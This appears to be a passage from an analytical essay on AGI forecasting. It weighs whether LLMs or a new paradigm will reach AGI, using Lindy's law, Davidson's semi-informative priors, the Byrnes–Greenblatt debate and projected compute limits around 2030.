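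In a follow-up discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still described AI as worse than humans at almost everything. He said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor.

Patel has changed his view of who would close this gap. In 2025 he called it "super implausible" that companies could first build an automated AI researcher and leave it to discover human-like learning, because the researcher would lack the basic learning abilities of a child. Sarma and colleagues describe a general form of this position, in which current systems might be unable to reach AGI and also unable to invent the architecture that could.

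The mathematics results persuaded him otherwise. AI had solved problems that defeated people for decades without being able to learn on the job, and Patel thinks AI research suits such a solver even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, and a list of settled conjectures gives them only part of it. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, and can find out by running it. (Patel also cites measurements of how much AI already speeds up research.)

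Patel's argument depends on good measures of general ability that the automated researchers can try to improve. Cindy Wu objected that defining such measures is most of the difficulty, since a system can often raise its score without gaining the ability the score is supposed to measure. Patel suggested several measures, including how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to that, and models went from below 1% to 100% on it while Patel still couldn't hand over his video editing to them. Wu's objection therefore looks stronger than he allows. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

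## How long a new approach would take to find and to catch up

AGI could still be near even if LeCun is right that LLMs can't reach it. Researchers would first have to find a better approach, and that approach would then have to overtake LLMs, which will have improved in the meantime. Either delay can be long while the other is short. Backpropagation caught on in 1986, but a network trained with it didn't change the field until 2012. The transformer, by contrast, beat the best translation programs in the same paper that introduced it.

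How long a new approach would take to find is harder to forecast than how long it would take to catch up, because nobody can extrapolate progress on an idea that doesn't exist yet. Forecasters have instead reasoned from how long earlier ideas took to find.

### The age of the last big idea

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blog's author, Scott Alexander, accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks when one might turn up. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has already lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. If an approach has been around for *t*₀ years, the chance that it lasts more than *t* further years is

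*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The transformer is nine years old. The chance that nothing as important appears for another nine years is therefore 9/18, or 50%, and the chance of a gap of at least three more years is 9/12, or 75%. That leaves a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years, which is about when many people who think LLMs will lead to AGI expect it to arrive.

The formula assumes that we are looking at the process at a random moment in its life. That gives a 25% chance that we are in its last quarter, in which case the time remaining is at most a third of the time already past. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) gives the example of a geyser with a sign saying that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. Someone walking past is extremely unlikely to arrive in the final hour before the next eruption. If it had instead erupted ten minutes ago, the formula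 would give an 86% chance of another eruption within the hour.

The result depends heavily on which event starts the clock. The table applies the formula to five of the landmarks on Alexander's list.

| Landmark | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of an equal advance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |
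| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 71% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |

Alexander chooses the landmark based on how much of the current approach a critic wants to replace. LeCun objects to LLMs but not to deep learning, so Alexander counts from 2017 in his case. Someone who also wants to replace deep learning should expect a longer wait, though Alexander doubts that AGI will require replacing it, since deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how brains learn. A critic who thinks LLMs need only one more advance as big as reasoning training could use the last row.

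The physicist Carlton Caves (2008) shows in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the formula holds only for something picked at random whose age is unknown. Once we know the age, our estimate of the time remaining should depend on how long things of that kind usually last. For example, the formula gives every dog a 50% chance of living to twice its present age. Caves offered J. Richard Gott, the astrophysicist who had popularised the formula, $1,000 bets at two-to-one odds that six of his colleagues' dogs, all over ten years old, would not live that long. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008.

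Caves concludes that the formula suits only phenomena with no identifiable time scale. This means that, before we take a phenomenon's current age into account, the probability of a total lifetime *T* must be proportional to 1/*T*². AI research has some time scales, such as the few years a doctorate takes, but we can't infer from them how long a paradigm should last, so the formula is easier to defend here than for a dog's lifespan. Alexander recommends it only for "conditions of true ignorance", and admits not knowing what the underlying distribution would mean for AI.

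*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on detecting alien technology, uses another version of the law, in which the average time remaining is proportional to the present age. If the two are equal, the chance of surviving is the square of the fraction Alexander uses, and the median wait for a successor to the transformer drops from nine years to 3.7. In Alexander's version, the average wait is infinite because extremely long waits are just likely enough to make it so.

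Calendar years may also be the wrong unit. Alexander expects the growing number of AI researchers to at least make up for easy ideas running out, so he treats his estimate as an upper bound on the wait. If research effort doubles every three years and we measure the wait in effort instead of time, the median wait would be only 2.7 years, because the field would by then have matched all its effort since 2017. But each unit of effort may find less than it used to, and nobody has good data on how much less for ideas of this size.

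Another weakness is that Alexander's 25% is the chance of an advance as big as the transformer, which might not be enough for AGI. If such advances arrive at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 67%, but the chance of at least two is about 30%. Even a very big advance may not provide what LLMs lack.

### Counting insights

The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a model in 2018 to estimate how many ideas remain. The model assumes that AI progresses by accumulating insights, meaning advances in understanding that let a machine do more with the same resources. A forecaster using it lists the insights so far and estimates what share of the total they make up.

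If insights have arrived at a steady rate for *t*₀ years and researchers now have a share *s* of what AGI needs, the time remaining is

*t*₀ × (1 − *s*) / *s*.

Counting from 1945, *t*₀ is 81 years. Someone who thinks researchers are halfway there should expect another 81 years of work, compared with 20 years if they are 80% of the way and about four if they are 95% of the way.

Nobody knows *s*, so the model spreads its bets with a Pareto distribution, which allows for the possibility that the total is enormous. If researchers have *n* insights, the chance that AGI needs more than *m* is (*n*/*m*)^*k*. At a steady rate of discovery, the chance of still not having AGI after *t* more years is then

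(*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*))^*k*.

With *k* = 1, this is the Lindy formula, counting from 1945, and it gives an 11% chance of AGI within ten years.

The Median Group's own figures are lower, at 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, according to Epoch AI's review of timeline models. In the simplified version above, they would correspond to a *k* of about 0.2, or roughly a one-in-seven chance that researchers were already more than halfway in 2018. When Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five such models, they gave this one 3%.

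The biggest difficulty is counting the discoveries. The modellers included those at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to the number found since 1945. This gives the transformer the same weight as much smaller ideas, even though Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the measurable gain over eleven years to it. The list also depends on hindsight. In 2016, a sensible researcher would have considered the LSTM essential and attention an addition to it.

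The rate of new insights may also change over time, slowing as easy ideas run out or rising as research budgets grow. And the model leaves out progress that comes from more compute. Some abilities that seemed in 2018 to need a new insight, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, turned out to come largely from training a bigger network on more text.

### Starting from decades of failure

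Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, uses even less information. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI research began, and who has since heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that AGI hasn't arrived. AGI here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

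The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failed attempt to build AGI, the chance of success in the following year is 1/66. The chance of failure in every one of the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 65/81, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by then.

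Davidson thinks this is much too high. Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success on the first attempt, so it implies that someone in 1956 should have been 91% sure of AGI within ten years. The result also depends on a trivial choice, since counting one attempt per month instead of one per year raises the 91% to 99%.

The solution is to choose a more sensible chance of success for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, then with Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly failures count, it falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures. The chance of success within the next *m* years is

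*m* / (*N* + *n* − 1 + *m*).

Davidson's central estimate of the chance of developing AGI in the first year of trying is 1/300. It is based partly on eleven ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields set out to build, which took a median of 75 years. Sixty-four years of failure only reduce the yearly chance to 1/364, and the formula then gives 16/379, or 4%, for AGI by 2036. Past failure has little effect, so anyone who gives a very low probability must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take centuries.

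Besides treating each year as an attempt, Davidson also treats each fixed percentage increase in the total work done by researchers, or in the compute used for the largest AI systems, as an attempt. Both have grown quickly, so the years to 2036 contain unusually many attempts.

| What counts as an attempt | First-year chance 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/100, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
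| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's weighted average gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, and other plausible assumptions gave 1% to 18%. He calls the result a "semi-informative prior" because he means it as a starting point, before looking at how AI systems actually perform.

For most forecasters, that omission is a decisive objection. The method gives the same answer whether the best current AI system can barely play draughts or can solve a Millennium Prize problem. It makes the most sense for someone who thinks LLMs provide no evidence about how close AGI is, and few critics believe that.

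In their simplest forms, all these calculations use the same formula with a different number of years. Alexander uses 9, an insight count that starts in 1945 uses 81, and Davidson's central calendar-year case, brought forward to 2026, uses 369. The resulting chances for the next ten years are 53%, 11% and 3%. Some of the difference is real, because Alexander is forecasting the next big idea and the others are forecasting AGI itself. The rest comes from the choice of how to count the years, which the formula doesn't settle. Alexander's figure seems the most relevant to a replacement for the transformer, but it isn't a measurement.

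### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first big commercial success built on it. Alexander argues that the next approach won't need as long, because developers spent most of those years scaling up and the compute now exists. Training compute did grow more than ten-thousandfold in three years, from about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the biggest model in the 2017 transformer paper to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3.

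Whether today's compute would be enough depends on the new approach, but the human brain offers a rough guide. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a common estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, a person's first twenty years take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 (2023) took over thirty times as much. A method as efficient as the brain could therefore run at full scale almost as soon as a large company decided to try it.

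But compute doesn't explain the whole delay. GPT-3 existed in 2020, and ChatGPT came out two and a half years later using broadly the same kind of model. In between, OpenAI learned to train models on human feedback so that they would follow instructions. Engineers also had to learn to keep very large training runs from failing, and much of that knowledge may not carry over to a different design.

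The next approach will face stronger competition too. In 2017 the transformer only had to beat programs that translated fairly well. A new method now has to beat systems that hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems before most customers will notice it. It might beat them in one area first, as the transformer did with translation, but that area will have to be one where LLMs are weak.

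### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work and how to make it safe, argued in 2025 that a new approach could catch up extremely fast. He regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units and simple enough for our rather small genome to specify. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has yet discovered and that LLMs lack.

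He thinks LLMs get their abilities almost entirely by imitating human text. This gives them impressive skills early, but it takes enormous amounts of compute and engineering. A brain-like system would have to learn everything from scratch, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Such a system would look useless for a long time. But any problem that could stop it from becoming superhuman would probably also have stopped it from using language or doing useful intellectual work, so by the time it could do those things, very little would be left to solve before it became superhuman.

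Byrnes expects that human-level AI of this kind could be trained from scratch on something like one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for LLMs in 2022. He guesses that it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, which he describes as figuring things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all fields. He thinks at most two years would pass between the method seeming irrelevant to AGI and its reaching superintelligence, and that this might even happen within a single training run.

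This doesn't imply that the discovery is close. People have been trying to understand the cortex for decades, and Byrnes says they have dozens of incompatible theories and no simulation of practical use. But if he is right, AGI will arrive at almost the same time as the discovery, and forecasters who watch LLM benchmarks will get no warning.

Byrnes thinks a simple core of intelligence could be hard to find, which might explain why nobody has already found such a powerful method. Many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. He concedes that valuable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases.

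### Why weaker versions would probably come first

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Byrnes that a new approach will exist in a weaker form before it is complete. Developers will use the weaker form as soon as it is useful, probably combined with LLMs. The new approach would then first improve existing systems, perhaps unusually fast, and only later compete with them.

Greenblatt also argues that before anyone can train a superhuman system on a gaming GPU, the same idea will work badly and need a thousand times more computation than a brain does. Companies with large computing clusters will have enough compute to use it anyway. He expects one of them to automate big parts of AI research this way more than a year before training on a gaming GPU becomes possible.

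A simple approach isn't necessarily quick to develop either. Greenblatt says the core of a modern LLM would fit in a thirty-page guide, but it took years of research to get from that core to today's systems. The evidence from Go is mixed. One version of AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best in about 25 hours of a single training run. But the field of computer Go took many years to cover the same range, and earlier programs that used human games and rules of thumb were already quite strong.

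Another reply is that evolution works by small steps and keeps a change only if it helps. Each part of the brain's algorithm should therefore have been useful when it appeared, and engineers who copied some of the parts should see some benefit. Engineers may copy the parts in a different order, though, which weakens this argument. People developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

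In response to the idea of merging, Byrnes argues that AI researchers already know about the other useful parts of the brain and use them where they help, so only the cortex's algorithm is missing. He also doubts that imitation would help a brain-like learner. In his example, if Alice automatically repeated whatever Bob said in a given situation, she would understand less than if she stopped to ask what he meant. Greenblatt thinks people learn a lot by absorbing what others do, and that a system that could do this with far more data than any person sees would become useful sooner.

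I think Greenblatt has the stronger argument about the first useful versions. Developers have strong commercial reasons to combine a promising new method with what they already have, which is how attention, tree search and reinforcement learning entered today's systems. His argument is weaker if the new method is useless until one last piece is found. No earlier AI paradigm worked quite like that, but there have been very few of them.

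Disagreement about how long a new approach would take to catch up affects estimates of when AGI will arrive less than disagreement about how long it would take to find. The table gives the chance that a new approach both appears and catches up within ten years, using Alexander's formula and the generous assumption that the first advance of the right size is enough.

| Clock starts with | Catches up at once | Takes two years | Takes five years |
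|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 53% | 47% | 36% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 38% | 33% | 24% |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 14% | 12% | 8% |

Replacing Byrnes's upper limit of two years with the five years the transformer took lowers the first row by 11 percentage points. Counting from 1967 instead of 2017 lowers the middle column by 35 percentage points.

### Who is looking

Several well-funded groups are now searching for a successor to today's LLMs, or at least for a large addition to them. One is Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose chief technology officer, Llion Jones, is one of the transformer's inventors. In September 2026 it announced its Frontier Intelligence Group, which gives researchers time for speculative work without pressure to improve benchmark scores. Sakana AI (2026) says that hallucination, poor handling of truly new situations and high energy use may be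 signs that the field needs another paradigm. It also warns that if researchers move away from current methods, "where we end up after one jump may end up looking worse."

Published work by the group's members includes the Continuous Thought Machine, which gives each artificial neuron its own small model to process its inputs over several steps. It represents information partly through which neurons are active in sync. Another project replaces backpropagation with a form of predictive coding, in which each part of a network adjusts itself using only local information, as neurons in the brain presumably do. Earlier versions of predictive coding struggled to train very deep networks, but this one can train networks of up to 1,000 layers. That removes one obstacle, but training a deep network is still a long way from building one that outperforms an LLM.

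A third project, done with NVIDIA, lets GPUs skip the inactive parts of a network, which saves time, memory and energy on language models with billions of parameters. If anything, these savings will make the transformer harder to replace.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is making a more direct challenge. He left Meta in late 2025 and raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The company is building world models based on JEPA, his method of predicting abstract summaries instead of raw details. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end at a conference in July. According to Tech Times, late-May papers from his circle support the kind of target that JEPA learns to predict but also show that current models remain brittle. In September, the company's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research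 and building phase", according to TechCrunch's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, already has a model. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a system that learns from text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes, and can produce up to a minute of video while the user controls the camera. Atlas may be a new direction for AI, but it is also a transformer pretrained on a great deal of data, and its performance improves with more compute. A forecaster who had predicted that world models would replace the present approach would have to decide whether Atlas counts as a replacement.

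Jerry Tworek led work on reinforcement learning at OpenAI and thought in 2024 that it might produce AGI the following year. He changed his mind after seeing models keep improving on tests without becoming equally reliable in the real world. He and Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models, founded Core Automation to build an architecture that keeps learning after release. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, describes their plans.

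Tworek thinks neither longer context windows nor repeated retraining will give models this ability. He wants to build a learning procedure into the network itself, so that it can select which experiences to keep and how to connect them with what it has already learned. Anil also objects that a transformer passes information through at most about a hundred layers before it has to produce some output. He regards long written reasoning as a patch that adds steps of calculation but produces them one token at a time. The founders say their architecture does not have to discard the transformer, but must run efficiently on real hardware to be useful.

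Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, after leaving OpenAI, to work solely on safe superintelligent AI. He said in an interview that models generalise much worse than people, but declined to explain his ideas for fixing this because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely. This secrecy makes the Lindy clock harder to read, because a successor to the transformer could exist inside one of these companies for a year or more before outsiders learned of it.

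The work these groups have disclosed fits Greenblatt's picture better than Byrnes's. Atlas is a transformer, LeCun's V-JEPA 2 contains one, and Core Automation may keep the transformer too. The predictive coding work is more radical because it changes how networks learn, but nobody has yet used it to do something LLMs can't. Byrnes could fairly reply that his theory predicts this, because the method he has in mind would look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeded.

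### Whether success starves the alternatives

Jones argues that the strength of the current paradigm has stifled the research freedom that produced it. The incentives he describes are real. A researcher who makes a small change to a transformer can expect a measurable improvement within months, while one who tries something entirely different will probably have worse results to publish. New approaches are also at a disadvantage because existing hardware and software suit the transformer.

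Alternatives to LLMs are still attracting investment. A billion dollars for a company whose founder calls LLMs a dead end would have been unthinkable when neural networks were out of fashion. Researchers are moving too. Louis Castricato had studied language models for almost eight years when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Alternatives may be getting a smaller share of a much larger total. If the field grows tenfold while the share of people working on alternatives falls from 20% to 5%, their number still rises two and a half times.

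The transformer's history also counts somewhat against Jones's argument. LSTMs were working well in 2017, and Google was using them for translation. That success gave researchers a reason to look for something faster, as well as the data and chips to test it. A dominant approach can therefore help researchers find its successor, particularly if the successor begins as an attempt to fix a flaw in the existing one.

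Alexander agrees that big laboratories won't risk much on new paradigms while LLMs still improve with scale, but he doesn't think this will delay AGI for long. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals they already have, and then he expects progress to resume where it left off.

A few months seems optimistic. Choosing between proposals would require large training runs, since small ones can be misleading, and each large run can take months. Alexander's two arguments are also in tension. The Lindy calculation assumes that discovery continues at its usual pace, but if laboratories ignore alternatives while scaling works, there may be fewer good proposals available when they need one.

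How much this neglect matters depends on how much computing power a new approach would need. Byrnes expects the discovery to come from people who experiment with small models and publish what they find. These people need time and a modest computer more than a large laboratory's support. But if the new approach shows its advantage only at great scale, as the transformer did, someone with a very large budget has to take it seriously before there is much evidence that it works.

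## Whether AGI that comes soon must come from present ideas

Even if a new approach could catch up with LLMs in two years, someone would have to find it first, and there is little time to do both before 2030. The present approach already has the researchers, the chips and the customers. If AGI comes soon, it will therefore probably come from methods already in use, and the sooner it comes, the more likely this is. This doesn't mean that AGI will come soon. Yudkowsky contrasted AGI in 2025 with AGI in 2040 on similar grounds.

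### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the present approach has a 30% chance of delivering AGI by 2030 and a 45% chance by 2040. A new approach has a 5% chance by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2040, and the two are independent. The chance that at least one of them delivers AGI by 2030 is

1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.335,

so if AGI exists by 2030, the chance that the present approach has delivered it is 0.30/0.335, or about 90%. The same calculation for 2040 gives 0.45/0.6425, or 70%.

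| When AGI first arrives | Chance of this | Present approach has delivered it | New approach has delivered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 34% | 90% | 15% |
| By 2040 | 64% | 70% | 54% |
| Between 2031 and 2040 | 31% | 46% | 68% |

The last two columns can add up to more than 100% because both approaches may succeed within the period.

The 70% for 2040 is a little misleading because it includes the cases in which AGI arrives by 2030. If AGI first arrives in the 2030s, the new approach is more likely to have produced it, even though the present approach has the better overall chance by 2040.

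The argument also depends on the present approach having a decent chance of reaching AGI. If a critic gives the present approach only a 5% chance by 2030, the same as the new approach, its share of early AGI falls from 90% to 51%. For someone certain that LLMs can't reach AGI, the share is zero however early the date.

### When one approach helps the other

LLMs and rival approaches aren't really independent. Investment in LLMs has paid for chips and trained engineers that a rival approach could use, and LLMs can help with research on that approach.

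If LLMs helped the new approach only after reaching AGI, the present approach's share of early AGI would rise. Suppose the new approach keeps its 5% overall chance by 2030, but has a 10% chance where LLMs succeed and about 3% where they don't. The present approach then accounts for 94% of early AGI, because the new one mostly succeeds where LLMs already have. But if LLMs that fall short of AGI can triple the new approach's chance to 15%, whether or not LLMs reach AGI, the present approach's share drops to 74%. This second case seems more realistic, because LLMs already provide much of that help.

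Researchers and commentators disagree about how much LLMs will contribute to the research. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, suggests that if LLMs' ability to do original conceptual work in mathematics keeps growing without limit, their ability to do conceptual work in general may too. They could then invent improvements to AI from outside deep learning. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects LLMs to be useful in the way that Google and programming libraries are, but not to become autonomous researchers. AI's mathematical results in 2026 fit Ruthenis's suggestion better, although inventing a new kind of learning algorithm takes more than solving a stated problem.

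If LLMs invented their own successor, the resulting AGI would be listed in the table under the new approach. Its arrival date would still depend on how quickly LLMs improved, so a forecaster who had followed only LLMs might predict the date correctly despite being wrong about the design.

### Prosaic AGI

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an early version of the conditional argument in 2016. Christiano used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behaviour and is built without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Developers would build it by running known learning algorithms with more computing power and adjusting the details. Christiano put the chance that people would build AGI this way at more than 10%, and thought it was much higher if powerful AI came relatively soon.

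Christiano took known methods seriously partly because someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete design for AGI could easily have given a 10% to 20% chance to the same family of methods that looked promising in 2016. Families of methods can evidently last a long time, even when most of the details change.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a present idea, as the decade since 2016 shows. Christiano thought then that a superhuman prosaic system would most likely learn by reinforcement learning. LLMs do use reinforcement learning, and neural networks are much older than 2016, but the transformer was introduced in 2017, and most of LLMs' general knowledge turned out to come from pretraining on text. If LLMs reach AGI by 2030, a forecaster who predicted in 2016 that AGI would come from neural networks will have been right, but any particular design they predicted will probably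 have been wrong.

Ryan Greenblatt gave a more recent estimate in the discussion of Byrnes's essay in June 2025. He thought that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that LLMs will have been the key paradigm. He included LLMs with further reinforcement learning on practical tasks in that paradigm, and he accepted full automation of AI research as a substitute for AGI. He said he hadn't considered the estimate very carefully, but he found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

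Greenblatt was less confident about what comes after AGI, and gave only about a 30% chance that scaling LLMs would basically be enough for superintelligence. He also gave a 10% chance that, before AI fully automates AI research, a sudden change of method would produce a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Greenblatt, 2025) discusses what more scaling would add once AI matches the best people.

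Odds of about two to one are far from certain. They are also lower than the invented example would suggest for a date between 2030 and 2040, but Greenblatt's question is stricter. He asked whether LLMs would be the main reason for success, whereas the example credits the present approach even if a rival got there first. Another participant in the discussion wanted to move Greenblatt's cutoff from 2035 to 2030 or 2032, because by then growth in compute would have to slow and easily available text would be running out. An earlier cutoff should raise the present approach's share.

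### If LLMs stall

The converse claim is that short timelines lose their support if LLMs stall. One critic of Byrnes's essay argued that people expect AGI so soon only because LLMs have succeeded. Neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm, and a stall in LLM progress would be no reason to think they were about to find it.

In the worked example, learning that the present approach cannot produce AGI by 2040 cuts the chance of AGI by 2030 from 34% to 5%, and the chance by 2040 from 64% to 35%. On those numbers, the critic is nearly right about 2030 but only partly right about 2040.

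A reply in the same discussion was based on the falling price of compute. By one rough estimate, a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ FLOP over a lifetime. In 2025 a training run of that size cost around $200,000, and the price should fall to about $30,000 within five years. If AGI needs about as much computation as a human lifetime, plenty of groups can now afford to experiment at the right scale, whether or not LLMs succeed. The critic asked why the comparison should be with one lifetime rather than with evolution, which also shaped the brain and involved much more computation. The person who made the argument gave both comparisons some weight and put the chance of AGI within ten years of LLM progress stalling at around 20%.

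Scott Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten, saying that the best way to forecast AI is to extrapolate from LLM scaling even if LLMs won't reach AGI, because he expects a new paradigm to continue the same trend. If so, a stall in LLM progress would hardly change the date of AGI. This is hard to reconcile with his own estimate that an advance as big as the transformer has only a 25% chance of appearing within three years. A past trend in LLMs is also weak evidence about how fast a completely different method would improve.

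### The argument over 2032

A long exchange in October 2025 was about how quickly a new approach could replace a failed one. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%. Bouchard set a high standard for AGI, requiring it to match people at learning from few examples, reliability, dealing with new situations and producing new ideas. Bouchard didn't think LLMs would ever meet this standard, and thought that even a better paradigm found soon was extremely unlikely to go from conception to working AGI in seven years.

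Byrnes, who also rejects LLMs as a route to AGI, objected only to the second part. He asked readers to imagine hearing in 2018 that, within seven years, a little-known approach would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and pass written exams in practically every subject. The prediction would have sounded absurd, but it came true. Without better information, Byrnes would start from roughly even odds that a new approach could go from obscure papers to AGI in seven years or less.

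Bouchard replied that LLMs had made a lot of progress in seven years but hadn't become AGI. If they become AGI within another two to seven years, the path from the first proof of concept will have taken nine to fourteen years. Bouchard also pointed out that backpropagation took about four decades to lead to AlexNet, counting from 1970, and that LeCun expected his own research plan to need at least a decade.

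The disagreement is partly about when to start counting. Backpropagation took decades counting from the first paper, but Byrnes counts from when an approach is about to stop being obscure. A future approach may already have spent its decades in obscurity. That possibility supports Byrnes's case for a fast finish, but it doesn't help predict when the approach will begin to emerge from obscurity.

Byrnes also thought the next approach would develop faster than LLMs did, because researchers now have far more compute and better software. A participant called titotal answered that much of this software is tuned to current methods, and said Byrnes's argument was like expecting the engineering behind Google searches to make LLMs instantaneous. Byrnes agreed that only some of the software would carry over. As an earlier example of software that did, he mentioned tools for running programs across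 many machines, which engineers built for cloud computing and later helped with deep learning.

Bouchard's figure is much too low for the evidence offered. If there were a 10% chance that somebody had already found the right idea or soon would, and a 10% chance of turning that idea into AGI by 2032, the chance of AGI by then would be 1% before counting LLMs at all. That is more than ten times Bouchard's limit. Bouchard admitted that the view about development time was an intuition and said that nobody can know what new science is coming, which is a better reason to give a wide range than a tiny number.

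Events have also weakened the case against LLMs. Bouchard suggested testing whether they could make original scientific discoveries and play unfamiliar video games, and noted that the best AI systems scored under 30% on ARC-AGI-2. Within about a year, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and other AI systems had mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and scored 91% on ARC-AGI-2. These results are not evidence of how fast a replacement for LLMs would develop, so they do not affect Bouchard's doubts about that.

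Byrnes's forecast fits the conditional argument. In 2025 he expected the next paradigm to take "probably 5 to 25 years" and was sceptical that it would take less than five, even though he expects a new approach to catch up almost at once. AGI before 2030 would therefore be a reason to suspect that he had been wrong about LLMs.

### Growth limits around 2030

A popular argument in 2025 was that AGI would either arrive by about 2030 or take considerably longer. Each year, training compute had been growing at least fourfold and better algorithms had been making each unit of it about three times as effective, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold. Most of that growth came from rapidly growing budgets and a growing research workforce, neither of which can keep growing this fast for long.

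The reason is the rising cost of training runs. Dario Amodei projected that a run of the size that trends implied for 2028 would cost about $10 billion. If compute per run grows fourfold each year while chips give 35% more computation per dollar, the cost roughly triples each year. A single run would then cost around $90 billion in 2030 and $770 billion in 2032.

The supply of chips is also limited. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that AI chips were using about 15% of the capacity of chip factories in May 2025. Two doublings would take that to 60%, and a third would require more factories. At one doubling a year, existing capacity would run out in early 2028. Redwood Research expected AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years after growth in compute slows, which would be around 2030 or 2031.

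To take another invented example of how this affects a timeline, suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute brings a 10% chance of AGI if it hasn't already arrived. Suppose also that effective compute grows twelvefold a year from 2027 to 2030, then either continues at that rate or slows to doubling each year.

| Growth after 2030 | AGI by 2030 | AGI in 2031–2040 | Total by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
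| Twelvefold a year | 37% | 43% | 80% |
| Twofold a year | 37% | 17% | 54% |

The slowdown makes AGI after 2030 less likely without making AGI by 2030 more likely, so a larger share of the remaining chance falls before 2030. People who quote the argument sometimes mistake the approaching limits for evidence that AGI is near.

As of late 2026, the slowdown has not begun, and training compute for leading language models is still growing about fivefold a year. Longer training runs will soon stop contributing to that growth. Money and chips are also still limited, but companies can build more factories, so growth is more likely to slow over several years than to stop in 2030.

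The predicted limit on research staff has held up less well because it assumed that the researchers would be people. If AI can do much of their work, research can keep growing after companies run out of qualified people to hire, although it will still need chips for experiments. Growth in physical compute still seems likely to slow around 2030, but the claim that AI progress must slow at the same time is much weaker than it was in 2025.

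A slowdown in compute would also hurt LLMs most, because they have relied on growing compute budgets. It would hardly affect the kind of method Byrnes expects, which could run on a single gaming GPU. The longer AGI takes to arrive after 2030, the more likely it is to have required a new idea.

### Which safety research would carry over

Christiano concluded that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, should focus mainly on prosaic AGI. He guessed that an hour of this work was perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later, and present methods are also most likely to produce it if it arrives early.

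In the first worked example, the cases in which the present approach has delivered AGI make up about 70% of the total value without weighting. That share rises to about 86% if we apply the same weighting as before, which counts work ten times as much when AGI arrives by 2030 as when it first arrives in the 2030s.

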